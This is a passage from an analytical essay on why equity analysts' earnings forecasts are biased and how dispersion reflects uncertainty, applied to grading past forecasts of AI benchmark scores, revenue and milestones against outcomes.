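A small model shows how such rewards would affect a consensus. Suppose an analyst's best estimate is *m*, the career penalty for a forecast *f* is *w* times its squared error, and each extra dollar of forecast earns a reward of 2λ. The analyst then chooses the *f* that makes

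$$w\,(f-A)^2 - 2\lambda f$$

as small as possible on average, where *A* is the actual earnings. The answer is

$$f = m + \frac{\lambda}{w}.$$

If λ/*w* is 5 cents for every analyst, each forecast is 5 cents too high, and so is the consensus, however many analysts contribute to it. The shift doesn't depend on how uncertain the analyst is. It grows when accuracy matters less to the analyst, which fits several of the patterns above: the bias is smaller for closely watched companies and just before the announcement, and recommendations are more slanted than earnings forecasts.

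The model assumes that brokerages reward optimism because it sells shares, which Hong and Kubik consider the most plausible explanation. But their data would look the same if prestigious brokerages wanted analysts whom company managers liked, and managers liked analysts who forecast high earnings.

### Keeping managers happy

Managers know more about a company's next results than anyone outside it, and an analyst who annoys them may lose access. Managers want optimistic forecasts early on but a low one just before results are announced, because investors seem to reward a company for beating the latest forecast, even if analysts have cut it several times.

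Suppose analysts forecast earnings of $1.08 a share at the start of a quarter, cut the forecast to $1.03 after the finance director privately hints that it is too high, and cut it again to $0.99 the week before the results. The company reports $1.00, and journalists write that it beat expectations. The analysts' first forecast was 8 cents too high, and their last was 1 cent too low.

Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki (2004), in *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts*, found that early forecasts for American companies were too high throughout the period from 1984 to 2001. In the 1980s the last forecasts were less optimistic than the early ones, but by the middle and late 1990s they were on average too low. In those years share options became a large part of executives' pay, and many companies allowed insiders to trade only in a short period after results came out. Executives who wanted to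 sell shares therefore cared a great deal about the price in that period.

Analysts' last forecast was too low 66% of the time for companies whose insiders went on to sell more shares than they bought, compared with 54% for other companies. Forecasts went from too high early in the quarter to too low at its end for 27% of the companies in the first group and 21% of those in the second.

Richardson and colleagues couldn't observe what managers told analysts, and part of the link may run the other way, since a company that does unexpectedly well beats its forecasts and its share price rises, which leads executives to sell. Their findings also seem to conflict with Guedj and Bouchaud's, which still show optimism a month before the results. That may be because the two studies measure bias differently and use different samples, and because analysts have time to cut their forecasts again in the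 final month.

Ke and Yu (2006) found that analysts whose forecasts moved from high to low in this way were more accurate and less likely to be fired. The result held whether or not the analyst's employer had an investment bank, which suggests that these analysts benefited by gaining information. If so, that information partly makes up for the bias, and an analyst who refused to follow the pattern might publish forecasts that were less biased but also less accurate.

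### A message for each audience

Analysts can please several groups at once because different people read different parts of a report. A "buy" recommendation may attract small investors, while a modest earnings forecast gives the company's managers a target to beat. *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2014) uses this to separate analysts who sincerely overrate a company from those who are strategically optimistic. Sincere optimists should be too positive in both the recommendation and the forecast, while strategic ones will pair a very positive recommendation with a comparatively low forecast.

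They found the second pattern often, and more often where analysts had stronger reasons to distort. In their 2009 working paper, they reported that analysts whose employer had a banking tie to the company were also more likely to lower their forecasts just before results. Analysts differed widely, but the same individuals kept doing it, so an analyst's record is some guide to how far to trust their next report.

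The pattern proves little about any one report, since an analyst may honestly think that a company will have a poor year and that its shares are cheap anyway. Across thousands of reports, though, sincere opinions would have no obvious reason to line up with the employer's interests. *The cost of speaking in two tongues* (Li and Xing, 2019) found that analysts who followed the pattern were less accurate about the companies concerned, but that those who had done so the year before were more likely to keep their position or avoid a demotion.

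### Optimism that needs no distortion

Published forecasts can be too high on average even if every analyst publishes exactly what they think. In 1997 Maureen McNichols and Patricia O'Brien found that analysts prefer to cover companies they view favorably and tend to say nothing about the others.

Suppose a company will earn $1.00 a share, and analysts' estimates are scattered around that figure with a standard deviation of 10 cents. If the roughly one in six analysts with estimates below $0.90 keep quiet, the rest average $1.03. If everyone below $1.00 keeps quiet, the rest average $1.08.

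The silence of pessimistic analysts makes published forecasts too optimistic only if analysts take their own research more or less at face value. If they gave it only the weight it deserved, they would already have moved their estimates toward the public view, and the published forecasts would be right on average across many companies. The tests for herding suggest that analysts give their own research too much weight. Their exaggerations largely cancel when analysts on both sides of the consensus publish, but if the pessimists stop publishing, only the optimistic exaggerations remain.

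The other innocent explanation is that company earnings are skewed. Zhaoyang Gu and Joanna Shuang Wu argued in 2003 that this happens because a company can lose far more in a bad year than it usually gains in a good one. If a company earns $2.00 a share in nine years out of ten and loses $3.00 in the tenth, its average earnings are $1.50 and its median is $2.00. An analyst who wants the smallest average miss will forecast the median every year and miss by 50 cents on average, compared with 90 cents for an analyst who always forecasts $1.50.

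| Forecast published every year | Average miss | Average bias | Years in which the forecast is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 (the median) | $0.50 | +$0.50 | 1 in 10 |
| $1.50 (the mean) | $0.90 | None | 1 in 10 |

The analyst who forecasts $2.00 when earnings average $1.50 has a bias of 50 cents, or a third of average earnings, by Guedj and Bouchaud's measure, even though the analyst is not optimistic. Gu and Wu found that forecasts were more optimistic for companies with more skewed earnings.

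Skewness can't be the whole explanation. If analysts were forecasting the median, their forecasts should be too high no more than half the time. But Chen and Jiang's error rates for American forecasts above and below the consensus imply that a clear majority were too high, even allowing for those that were exactly right.

More recent data also point to honest misjudgment. The NBER's *Are There Predictable Errors in Investor Expectations?* (2026) summarizes research by Francesco Bianchi, Do Lee, Sydney Ludvigson and Sai Ma on forecasts from 2005 to 2023. Analysts kept forecasting earnings growth of roughly 10% to 20% a year, even in the 2008 financial crisis, when earnings collapsed. Gu and Wu's argument would lead us to expect a few terrible years like that. But a statistical model that used only information available at the time predicted more of the downturns, and its forecasts were 63%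 more accurate than the median analyst's. The model drew on credit risk and Treasury markets, which had moved before earnings fell, while the analysts mostly extended recent trends.

### What happened when the incentives changed

If money causes the optimism, changing how analysts are paid should reduce it. The largest attempt was the Global Research Analyst Settlement of 2003, which ended enforcement cases by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and other authorities against investment banks that had published slanted research to win business during the internet bubble. It eventually covered twelve banks and two individual analysts. The banks had to pay fines, separate their analysts from their bankers, pay for independent research and print standard disclosures, as the law firm Freshfields explains in *SEC Retires Global Research Analyst Settlement*. Analysts and bankers could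 speak to each other only with a chaperone.

Ohad Kadan and colleagues reported in 2009 that recommendations became less optimistic after the Settlement and the related rules. Analysts with a banking tie were no longer more likely than others to issue a favorable recommendation, although they were still reluctant to issue an unfavorable one. We would expect this if banking business had been inflating recommendations.

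Earnings forecasts are harder to interpret. The bias Guedj and Bouchaud measured was small again by 2003, but it had also nearly vanished in the mid-1990s, before any reforms, and the internet bubble had burst in the meantime. The NBER's figures show that analysts then kept overestimating earnings growth for most of the next two decades. This is consistent with Lin and McNichols's finding that banking ties hardly affected earnings forecasts.

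The court has now lifted the last of the Settlement's special conditions, according to *Time to Move On* by Robert Cook, who runs the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulatory body. The banks still bound by the conditions had asked for this in 2025, and the SEC agreed on December 5 of that year (*Global Research Analyst Settlement*, 2025). FINRA's Rule 2241 has addressed the same issues since 2015. It bars bankers from reviewing draft research, supervising analysts or influencing their pay, and it bars analysts from soliciting banking business. The rule also applies to more than 250 firms that weren't part of the Settlement.

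Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, objected that analysts might become corrupt again without the chaperones, and gave the example of an analyst who improperly sought a role for their employer in a 2014 IPO. Cook replied that the analyst's firm had never been part of the Settlement, that several firms that were part of it had broken the rules over the same IPO, and that FINRA had punished them all. This is a fair reply to the example, but it also shows that neither the Settlement nor FINRA's rules stopped the conduct. The FINRA rule Cook is defending may also change. FINRA's agenda for October 2026 includes plans to streamline its research rules, on which it was still gathering views.

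Fund managers traditionally paid for research through their trading commissions, so brokerages earned money from reports that persuaded clients to trade. In 2018 the European Union's MiFID II rules began requiring fund managers to pay for research separately, though Britain and the EU have both since relaxed the requirement. Researchers found that fewer analysts covered European companies afterwards and that the remaining forecasts were more accurate. Better incentives may have improved the forecasts, but average accuracy would also have risen if brokerages had dismissed their weakest analysts and the rest had forecast as before.

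Mergers between brokerages offer cleaner evidence, because when two firms that cover the same company merge, they seldom keep both analysts, usually for reasons unrelated to that company. In a 2010 paper, Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk used such mergers to study how losing a competitor affects the remaining analysts. Companies that lost an analyst got more optimistic forecasts the next year than similar companies did, and the effect was strongest where few analysts had covered the company before the merger.

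Averaging more forecasts does not reduce a bias they share, but Hong and Kacperczyk's finding suggests that competition for the same readers can, because it changes what forecasters publish. An analyst is less free to flatter a company if a rival is telling clients the truth about it. Competition has this effect only if forecasts are public and readers compare them, so the finding gives no reason to expect the same benefit from adding people to an anonymous survey.

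### The cause decides the remedy

The record suggests that disclosure, the usual remedy for paid distortion, helps only partly. Investors could easily find out which bank had underwritten an IPO, and the share price rose 2.7% over three days when that bank's analyst recommended it, against 4.4% when other analysts did. That difference could be due to chance, and it was far too small to allow for the 18-point gap that opened between the two groups over the next year.

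A better approach is to separate the conflicted forecasters from the independent ones and compare their averages. If two groups forecast the same outcome, both face the same surprises, so subtracting one group's average from the other's cancels the shared error. This leaves the difference in their biases, plus some individual error. Suppose there are 20 conflicted analysts and 10 independent ones, and their individual errors have a standard deviation of 10 cents. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of √(100/20 + 100/10), or about 3.9 cents, which is too large to detect a 5-cent distortion for one company. Averaged over 100 companies, the standard error falls to 0.4 cents, and the distortion is obvious. The method doesn't require knowing the actual earnings, so it also works for forecasts that won't resolve for decades. Its weakness is that the groups may differ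 in knowledge as well as in interests, so an insider's forecast may be higher because the insider knows something the others don't.

Selection needs a different correction, because the published forecasts may all be sincere and the bias comes from the missing ones. If ten analysts covered a company last year and the two gloomiest have stopped publishing, one can assume that their forecasts would have been the lowest and take the median of all ten, which is the average of the third- and fourth-lowest of the eight published forecasts. When the missing forecasters belong to a recognizable group, reweighting can also correct the bias. The Forecasting Research Institute does this when it adjusts LEAP for the kinds of expert who were more likely to accept its invitation. Stricter conflict-of-interest rules would not correct for selection. Reweighting also wouldn't help against paid distortion if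 the same source pays everyone on the panel.

If the bias comes from skewed outcomes, the forecasters don't need correcting. Whoever collects the forecasts has to choose whether to ask for a median or a mean, and score the answers accordingly. The same applies to timelines, but the skew runs the other way. Dates have a long tail on the late side, since a technology can be delayed by decades but can't arrive before today. If someone gives an honest median for each of many milestones, the events will therefore come later than forecast on average, even though half of them come earlier. A researcher who scored those forecasts by their average error would wrongly conclude that the forecaster tends to predict dates that are too early.

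Feedback is the natural remedy for only one cause of analysts' optimism, honest misjudgment, yet analysts get more feedback than almost any other forecasters and are still too optimistic. The people in Bianchi and colleagues' surveys showed little sign of learning from past errors. Perhaps the feedback is too noisy. When the typical error is 150% of earnings and the bias is 10%, an analyst would need about 900 independent results before the bias was two standard errors from zero. An analyst who covers 15 companies would need 60 years of annual results to collect that many. Feedback on a group's record arrives much faster, because a research team can combine thousands of forecasts and give each analyst the average error. Forecasters of AI could get the same kind of feedback on questions that resolve within a year, if enough of those questions are independent of one another.

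## Which way scored AI forecasts have erred

Enough questions about AI have been settled since 2021 to show which way each group of forecasters has tended to err. Most groups expected benchmark scores and company revenue to rise more slowly than they did, which is the opposite of equity analysts' usual error. Company leaders' forecasts were somewhat too early, and most people overestimated a few things, such as public concern about AI.

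### Who gains from early or late dates

Company leaders who are raising money have the most obvious interest in early dates, because investors will pay more for a company that seems two years from human-level AI than for one that seems twenty years away. Early dates can also hurt these leaders, because a government that expects human-level AI soon may regulate it. Safety researchers benefit from early dates too, because their work looks more urgent and attracts donors, but they lose credibility when a predicted date passes uneventfully.

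Other people have reasons to prefer late dates for AGI. If scaling up language models leads to AGI within a few years, academics who have spent their careers on a different approach may see their work overtaken. Critics of the AI industry have readers who want to hear that it is overselling its products. Superforecasters have a reputation for caution, and cautious forecasts have usually scored well. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, individual forecasters did not beat a rule that always predicted no change. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, this was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that never happened.

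People's existing beliefs also influence where they work. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff and 39% of American adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff, but 5% of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. The staff have an interest in the company's success, but they also see new models before the public does, and many presumably joined because they already expected rapid progress.

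### Forecasts and outcomes

Most of the forecasts in the table are medians. "Too low" means only that the outcome was higher than the forecast. The AI Digest, a website and newsletter about AI, ran the survey behind seven of the rows, and Epoch AI helped analyze the results.

| Forecasters and date | Question | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2021 | Best score on MATH, June 2022 | 13% | 50% | Too low |
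| Superforecasters, 2022 | Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% chance | Happened, July 2025 | Too low |
| Domain experts, 2022 | Same question | 8.6% chance | Happened, July 2025 | Too low |
| ESPAI researchers, 2024 | Year AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems | About 2054 | 2026 | Too late |
| AI Digest respondents, around the end of 2024 | RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Close |
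| Same | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| Same | Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| Same | OSWorld, end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| Same | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Close |
| Same | Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Same | Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% | Too high |
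| LEAP experts, late 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | Too low |
| LEAP public, spring 2026 | METR 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours | 3.1 hours by May | Too low |
| LEAP experts and superforecasters, spring 2026 | Same question | 3.4 and 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by May | Probably too low |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Too high |
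| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | OpenAI's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly too low |
| Demis Hassabis, early 2025 | AI solves a Millennium Prize Problem | Mid-2026 | September 2026 | Slightly too early |
| Elon Musk | AI smarter than any human | End of 2025 | Not by then | Too early |

### Superforecasters, experts and the public

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which superforecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted AI scores on MATH, a set of high-school contest problems. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, the best model had scored about 7% when the test came out in January 2021. The superforecasters thought a score above 20% by June 2022 was extremely unlikely, but the best model by then scored 50%. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, they expected 57% and the result was 68%.

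Steinhardt's own forecast for MATH had been even lower. Steinhardt forecast again in mid-2022, and the results a year later fell at the 41st percentile of the forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, about what a well-calibrated forecaster would see. Sarma and colleagues conclude that machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. Much of the evidence that the researchers improved is Steinhardt's own record.

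The 2022 tournament had more participants and gave a similar result. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on four AI questions, domain experts had given the actual outcome an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, so they did not underestimate new technology in general. Superforecasters expected direct air capture plants to remove 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the plants removed 0.01 million. Over all 38 settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

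Discussion between experts and superforecasters may have made one of their AI forecasts worse. Both groups predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost only about $100 million to $180 million. A 2023 post on Planned Obsolescence said the largest run would probably pass $1 billion by 2025. A reader commented on the post that the experts had started with much higher figures and lowered them after the debate, while the superforecasters raised theirs by less.

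LEAP's first coding forecasts were also too low. LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) is a set of difficult programming problems, and in a survey that closed on December 20, 2025, the median expert expected the best score to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon afterward. But that was only five correct answers out of 15. A model with a true success rate of 14% would get five or more right about one time in twenty, and the forecast was for the best score among many models, which makes a lucky result more likely. The miss is therefore less dramatic than it looks, though Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%.

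Todd took part in LEAP and graded those forecasts too. On FrontierMath, Todd was more bullish than most of the panel but still expected only 32% by the end of 2026. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes a June 2026 update that corrected errors in 42% of the problems, which could have raised scores without any improvement in the models. But AI reached 40% before the update, so the forecast was too low on the old version as well.

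METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, measures the software tasks that AI can complete by how long they would take a human expert. In spring 2026, LEAP asked how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. That length was 1.5 hours when the survey opened and had reached 3 hours 6 minutes by the time it closed, so the public's forecast for December was out of date within weeks.

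Todd's comparison of October 2026 found that superforecasters and the public expected the slowest progress, and that experts did somewhat better. That ranking may already be changing. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters expected slightly more progress than experts did on the METR question. Superforecasters thought AI would reach a horizon of eight hours in 2028, while experts said 2030 and the public said 2037. A planner who had learned in 2022 to add more to superforecasters' figures than to experts' would now be making the larger correction to the wrong group.

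### The Millennium Prize Problem

In September 2026, AI solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. More than a thousand AI researchers had answered ESPAI in December 2024, and their median date for solving a problem of that kind was about 28 years too late. Metaculus users were closer but also too late, with a median of December 2035 in *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024). However, only 17 people had forecast, and the question required AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal.

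In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), conducted a year before the solution, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Todd gave 7% for 2027. LEAP's 2027 question will probably still resolve as "no", because the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, must first recognize the solution, and it waits at least two years after publication. Someone who foresaw the solution and answered 100% for 2027 would then get the worst possible score.

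Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, noticed the two-year rule and gave 2% for 2027 but 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Mayland says the biggest influence was Hassabis's remark in early 2025 that Google DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems, which Mayland had to judge as hype or not. Hassabis was about two months too early, although OpenAI solved one first. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, made a similar forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI, called it "pure fantasy".

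### People who already expected fast progress

The AI Digest recruited its 421 respondents mainly through X and its newsletter. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Two of their five benchmark forecasts were nearly exact, two were too low and one was too high. The forecasts should have been much too bullish if safety-minded people exaggerate how fast AI is moving. The accurate forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck, because some respondents answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which had already raised the best score on that test from 2% to 24%.

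Revenue surprised the forecasters most. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, but that was several months old, and the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure. The outdated figure therefore explains roughly 40% of the shortfall, and the rest came from revenue growing faster than forecast. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she had been too bullish on benchmarks and much too bearish on revenue.

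The respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity and 65% for the ability to act autonomously, but only 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. Because the company decides these ratings, the forecasters had to predict its judgment as well as its technology, and some thought it would be reluctant to report bad news.

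Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the others, but their forecasts were no more accurate. Those who expected it later did slightly better, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

### *AI 2027* and company leaders

The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, describes AI taking over coding and then reaching superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the pace of actual progress with the pace in their scenario. If a gain takes six months instead of the scenario's four, the pace is 67%. They estimated the overall pace of measurable progress at about 65% in February 2026 and about 75% by July. Todd's figure is 70% to 90%.

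At 65% of the scenario's pace, the 21 months from its publication to January 2027 become 32, so its most dramatic year would start in December 2027 and end in mid-2029. At 75%, that year would start around August 2027 and end around December 2028.

The single percentage averages over categories of prediction whose results varied a lot, and it depends on how the predictions are counted. Averaging the individual predictions instead gave 75% in February, though Lifland and Kokotajlo think that is a worse indicator. The time horizon on coding tasks grew at 104% of the pace their model was meant to show, but at 66% of the pace on their published graph, which contained an error. By September 2026 Anthropic's revenue was around $65 billion a year, ahead of the $38 billion the scenario gave for the largest AI company.

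Nine months after the first grading, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) found that the scenario had been too slow on another measure. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* uses METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They calculated that this pace was five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. Their calculation concerns the current speed of research at one company, so it can be right even though benchmark scores and valuations since April 2025 have lagged behind the scenario on average.

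Company leaders were the other group whose forecasts Todd found too early. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they predicted in six months took six to eighteen. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades well-known public predictions, shows a much worse record. By September 2026, only one of five settled predictions had come true, the safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. Musk, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had all given dates that were too early.

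### How much the scores prove

The choice of which statements to score can make forecasts look either too early or too late. The ledger collects the most publicized predictions, which tend to be bold. Early forecasts also come due first. Suppose one person dates an event to 2025, another to 2045, and it happens in 2035. From 2026 to 2034, the only recorded miss is the forecast that was too early. The ledger still lists as pending Yann LeCun's forecast that human-level AI was a decade away. Starting from an event that has happened, such as the Millennium solution, and looking up earlier predictions about it creates the opposite bias, because most of the wrong ones will have been too late. Questions that ask for a number on a fixed date avoid both problems, so LEAP's benchmark questions and the AI Digest survey are better evidence than any collection of quotations.

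Graders can also score a forecast on a different claim from the one it made. Hinton said in 2016 that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years and that hospitals should stop training new ones. The ledger scored his forecast by whether AI had displaced radiologists. The number of radiologists in the United States grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023, which shows the advice about training was wrong but doesn't directly test the claim about performance.

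A low probability isn't wrong just because the event happens. If a perfect forecaster gives a hundred events a 2.3% chance each, two or three of them will occur on average. The Olympiad result favors the experts over the superforecasters because the experts gave it 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying such ratios across the tournament's four AI questions gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor, but this assumes that the outcomes were unrelated, and they all depended on how quickly language models improved. If they amount to one event, the ratio is closer to 3 to 1.

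Many rows of the table overlap in the same way. MATH, the Olympiad, FrontierMath and the Millennium problem are all about mathematics, and a forecaster who underestimated how fast AI would learn mathematics would have missed on all four. The whole table might contain only three separate surprises, in mathematics, coding and revenue. Under the earlier rule for corrections, three outcomes justify subtracting a bias only if it exceeds 58% of the typical shared error.

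Benchmarks also don't measure everything that people mean by progress in AI. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, scored 69 questions from a contest that began in 2019. The forecasts showed no overall bias, but users had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of new research papers, and these errors canceled when Prieto pooled them. Some of the other measures had little to do with AI progress. For example, the list of the world's fastest supercomputers consists largely of machines that run scientific simulations.

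The researchers ESPAI surveyed in 2016 also made errors in both directions. They expected language skills to come later than they did, and game-playing and robotics to come sooner. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now and were right. There is therefore good evidence that forecasters have underestimated the pace of progress in benchmark scores and company revenue, but much weaker evidence that they have done so for changes that depend on robots, hospitals or public opinion.

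### Would an optimism discount have helped?

Guedj and Bouchaud found that analysts' earnings forecasts were roughly a tenth too high one month before the announcements. Cutting each of the AI Digest's six forecasts of benchmark scores and revenue by a tenth would have made five of them worse. Only the SWE-bench Verified forecast would have improved, from 7 points too high to 2 points too low. The revenue forecast, already $14.4 billion too low, would have been $16 billion too low.

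The same discount would have made LEAP's experts more wrong about LiveCodeBench Pro and the public more wrong about METR's time horizon. It would also have reduced the tiny chance that superforecasters gave to an Olympiad gold. For ESPAI, a discount means a later date, so adding a tenth to the 29-year wait that researchers predicted for a Millennium solution moves the date from about 2054 to about 2057, although the actual wait was less than two years.

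The discount would have improved company leaders' forecasts on average, because their dates were too early. A moderate discount would also have improved *AI 2027*'s benchmark forecasts, but not its revenue forecasts. But a leader's date can need very little adjustment. Hassabis forecast a year and a half, and the actual time was about 20 months. Stretching his forecast by half, which is well within Todd's rule of thumb, would have moved it to spring 2027 and increased the error from two months to seven.

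Reversing the correction and making every other group's forecasts faster would be equally risky, because forecasters learn. Todd, for example, gave too little weight to the faster trend that began in 2024 and misread how benchmark scores grow, but had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025. A group's past errors are most useful for finding mistakes in method, which forecasters can fix without assuming that everyone will keep missing by the same amount.

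### Extrapolating benchmark scores in log-odds

One such mistake is misreading how scores grow. A benchmark score can't go below 0% or above 100%, so it tends to rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Todd realized that a rise from 2% to 4% was about as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. A forecaster who counts percentage points will therefore see almost no progress just before scores start to rise quickly.

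A simple model shows where the curve comes from. Suppose that a model of ability *a* solves a question of difficulty *d* with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a-d)}}.$$

Rearranging this gives

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a - d.$$

The left side is the log-odds of the score, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. If ability rises by the same amount every year, the log-odds rise in a straight line even though the score doesn't, so forecasters should convert past scores to log-odds, extend that line and convert back.

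Suppose a benchmark score rises from 10% to 20% in six months. If it keeps gaining 10 percentage points every six months, it will reach 60% two years later. The odds rose from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25. If they keep growing by that factor every six months, they will reach about 6.4 in two years, which is a score of about 87%.

The LEAP experts' forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro look odd on this scale. When the institute asked the question, the best models had each solved one of the 15 problems, or about 7%. The median forecasts were 14% after one year and 33% four years later. The log-odds would therefore rise by 0.82 in the first year but by only 0.28 a year after that, about a third of the pace. Continuing at the first year's rate would have given a forecast of about 81% for 2030. The experts may have had reasons to expect a slowdown, such as harder problems in later versions of the test,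 but forecasters who think in percentage points can also predict a slowdown without meaning to.

The method needs an adjustment near the top of a benchmark, because some questions have wrong answer keys and no model can score 100%. If the highest achievable score is *c*, the quantity to extrapolate is ln(*p*/(*c* − *p*)). When this quantity rises by 1.5, a score of 60% becomes 87% if every question is sound, but 81% if a tenth of them are broken. The score on SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software problems, was about 81% at the end of 2025, but respondents had expected 88%. Epoch AI cites estimates that between 5% and 10% of the benchmark's questions are flawed, but doubts that this explains the whole shortfall.

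## Does disagreement measure uncertainty?

Too few AI forecasts have been resolved for anyone to calculate a reliable margin of error from them. Disagreement among forecasters looks like the next best guide. Readers tend to trust the result if a thousand experts give similar dates, and tend not to if the dates are scattered over a century.

Investors use the dispersion of analysts' forecasts as a measure of uncertainty because it is available for thousands of companies, while few analysts publish a range around their own figure. Economists have long used disagreement about next year's inflation in the same way. This works if panels that disagree more also tend to be further from the truth. It fails when forecasters agree because they all rely on the same poor information, or disagree because each knows something useful that the others don't.

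### Separating shared from own uncertainty

Barron, Kim and colleagues (1998), in *Using Analysts' Forecasts to Measure Properties of Analysts' Information Environment*, worked out what dispersion can reveal. In their model, all analysts have the same public information about a company's earnings, each also has private research, and each publishes the best estimate from the two. Let *D* be the dispersion of the forecasts, given as a variance, *C* the expected square of the shared error, *V* the expected squared error of a typical analyst, and *SE* that of the average of *N* forecasts. As in the earlier model of shared and own error,

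$$V = C + D \quad \text{and} \quad SE = C + \frac{D}{N}.$$

*D* contains only own error. But once companies have reported their earnings, a researcher also knows *SE* and can solve for the rest:

$$C = SE - \frac{D}{N} \quad \text{and} \quad V = SE + \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right) D.$$

Suppose ten analysts cover each of several hundred similar companies. Their forecasts have a variance, *D*, of 16 (a standard deviation of 4 cents), and the squared error of their average forecast is 65.6 (a typical miss of 8.1 cents). Then *C* is 64 and *V* is 80, so 80% of a typical analyst's uncertainty is shared with the others. If the analysts' research is equally good, the variance of the public information is *V*²/*C*, or 100, and that of each analyst's research is *V*²/*D*, or 400. The public information is then typically off by 10 cents and each analyst's research by 20.

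The model also shows why dispersion can mislead. In this table the public information is always off by 10 cents, and only the quality of the private research changes:

| Typical error of each analyst's private research | Dispersion (standard deviation) | Typical error of one analyst | Typical error of a large panel's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No private research | 0 cents | 10 cents | 10 cents |
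| 20 cents | 4 cents | 8.9 cents | 8 cents |
| 10 cents | 5 cents | 7.1 cents | 5 cents |
| 5 cents | 4 cents | 4.5 cents | 2 cents |

Analysts with no research of their own agree perfectly and make the least accurate forecasts. Two of the panels have the same dispersion, 4 cents, but one panel's average forecast is four times as accurate as the other's. If disagreement grows, the analysts may have become more confused, or they may have started doing their own research.

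The method needs many comparable cases, because the squared error for one company in one year is a single noisy draw. It also assumes that analysts publish their best estimates. If they were optimistic on average, *SE* would increase and look like shared uncertainty, and if they herded, *D* would fall. The more basic problem for AGI is that nobody can know *SE* until the event has happened.

### What dispersion is worth to investors

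Dispersion does carry some information about errors. For companies in the S&P index, Guedj and Bouchaud found a correlation of 0.46 between the dispersion of forecasts and the size of the consensus error. This is stronger than it sounds, because even a perfect measure of uncertainty would not have a correlation of 1 with the size of the error. A forecast with a typical error of 10 cents will sometimes miss by 1 cent and sometimes by 20. If errors are normally distributed, a perfect measure would have a correlation of only about 0.51 when the standard deviation of uncertainty across companies is half its mean, and no more than 0.80 however much uncertainty varied.

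The correlation of 0.46 may overstate how well dispersion predicts error. Guedj and Bouchaud pooled forecasts from many years and from every month before the announcement. Errors and dispersion both shrink as the announcement approaches, and both fell between the late 1980s and 2004, so part of the correlation may come only from these shared trends. In their fitted line, the average error was above zero even when analysts agreed perfectly, and each extra cent of dispersion went with more than a cent of extra error. An investor could therefore use dispersion to rank forecasts by reliability, but not as a margin of error.

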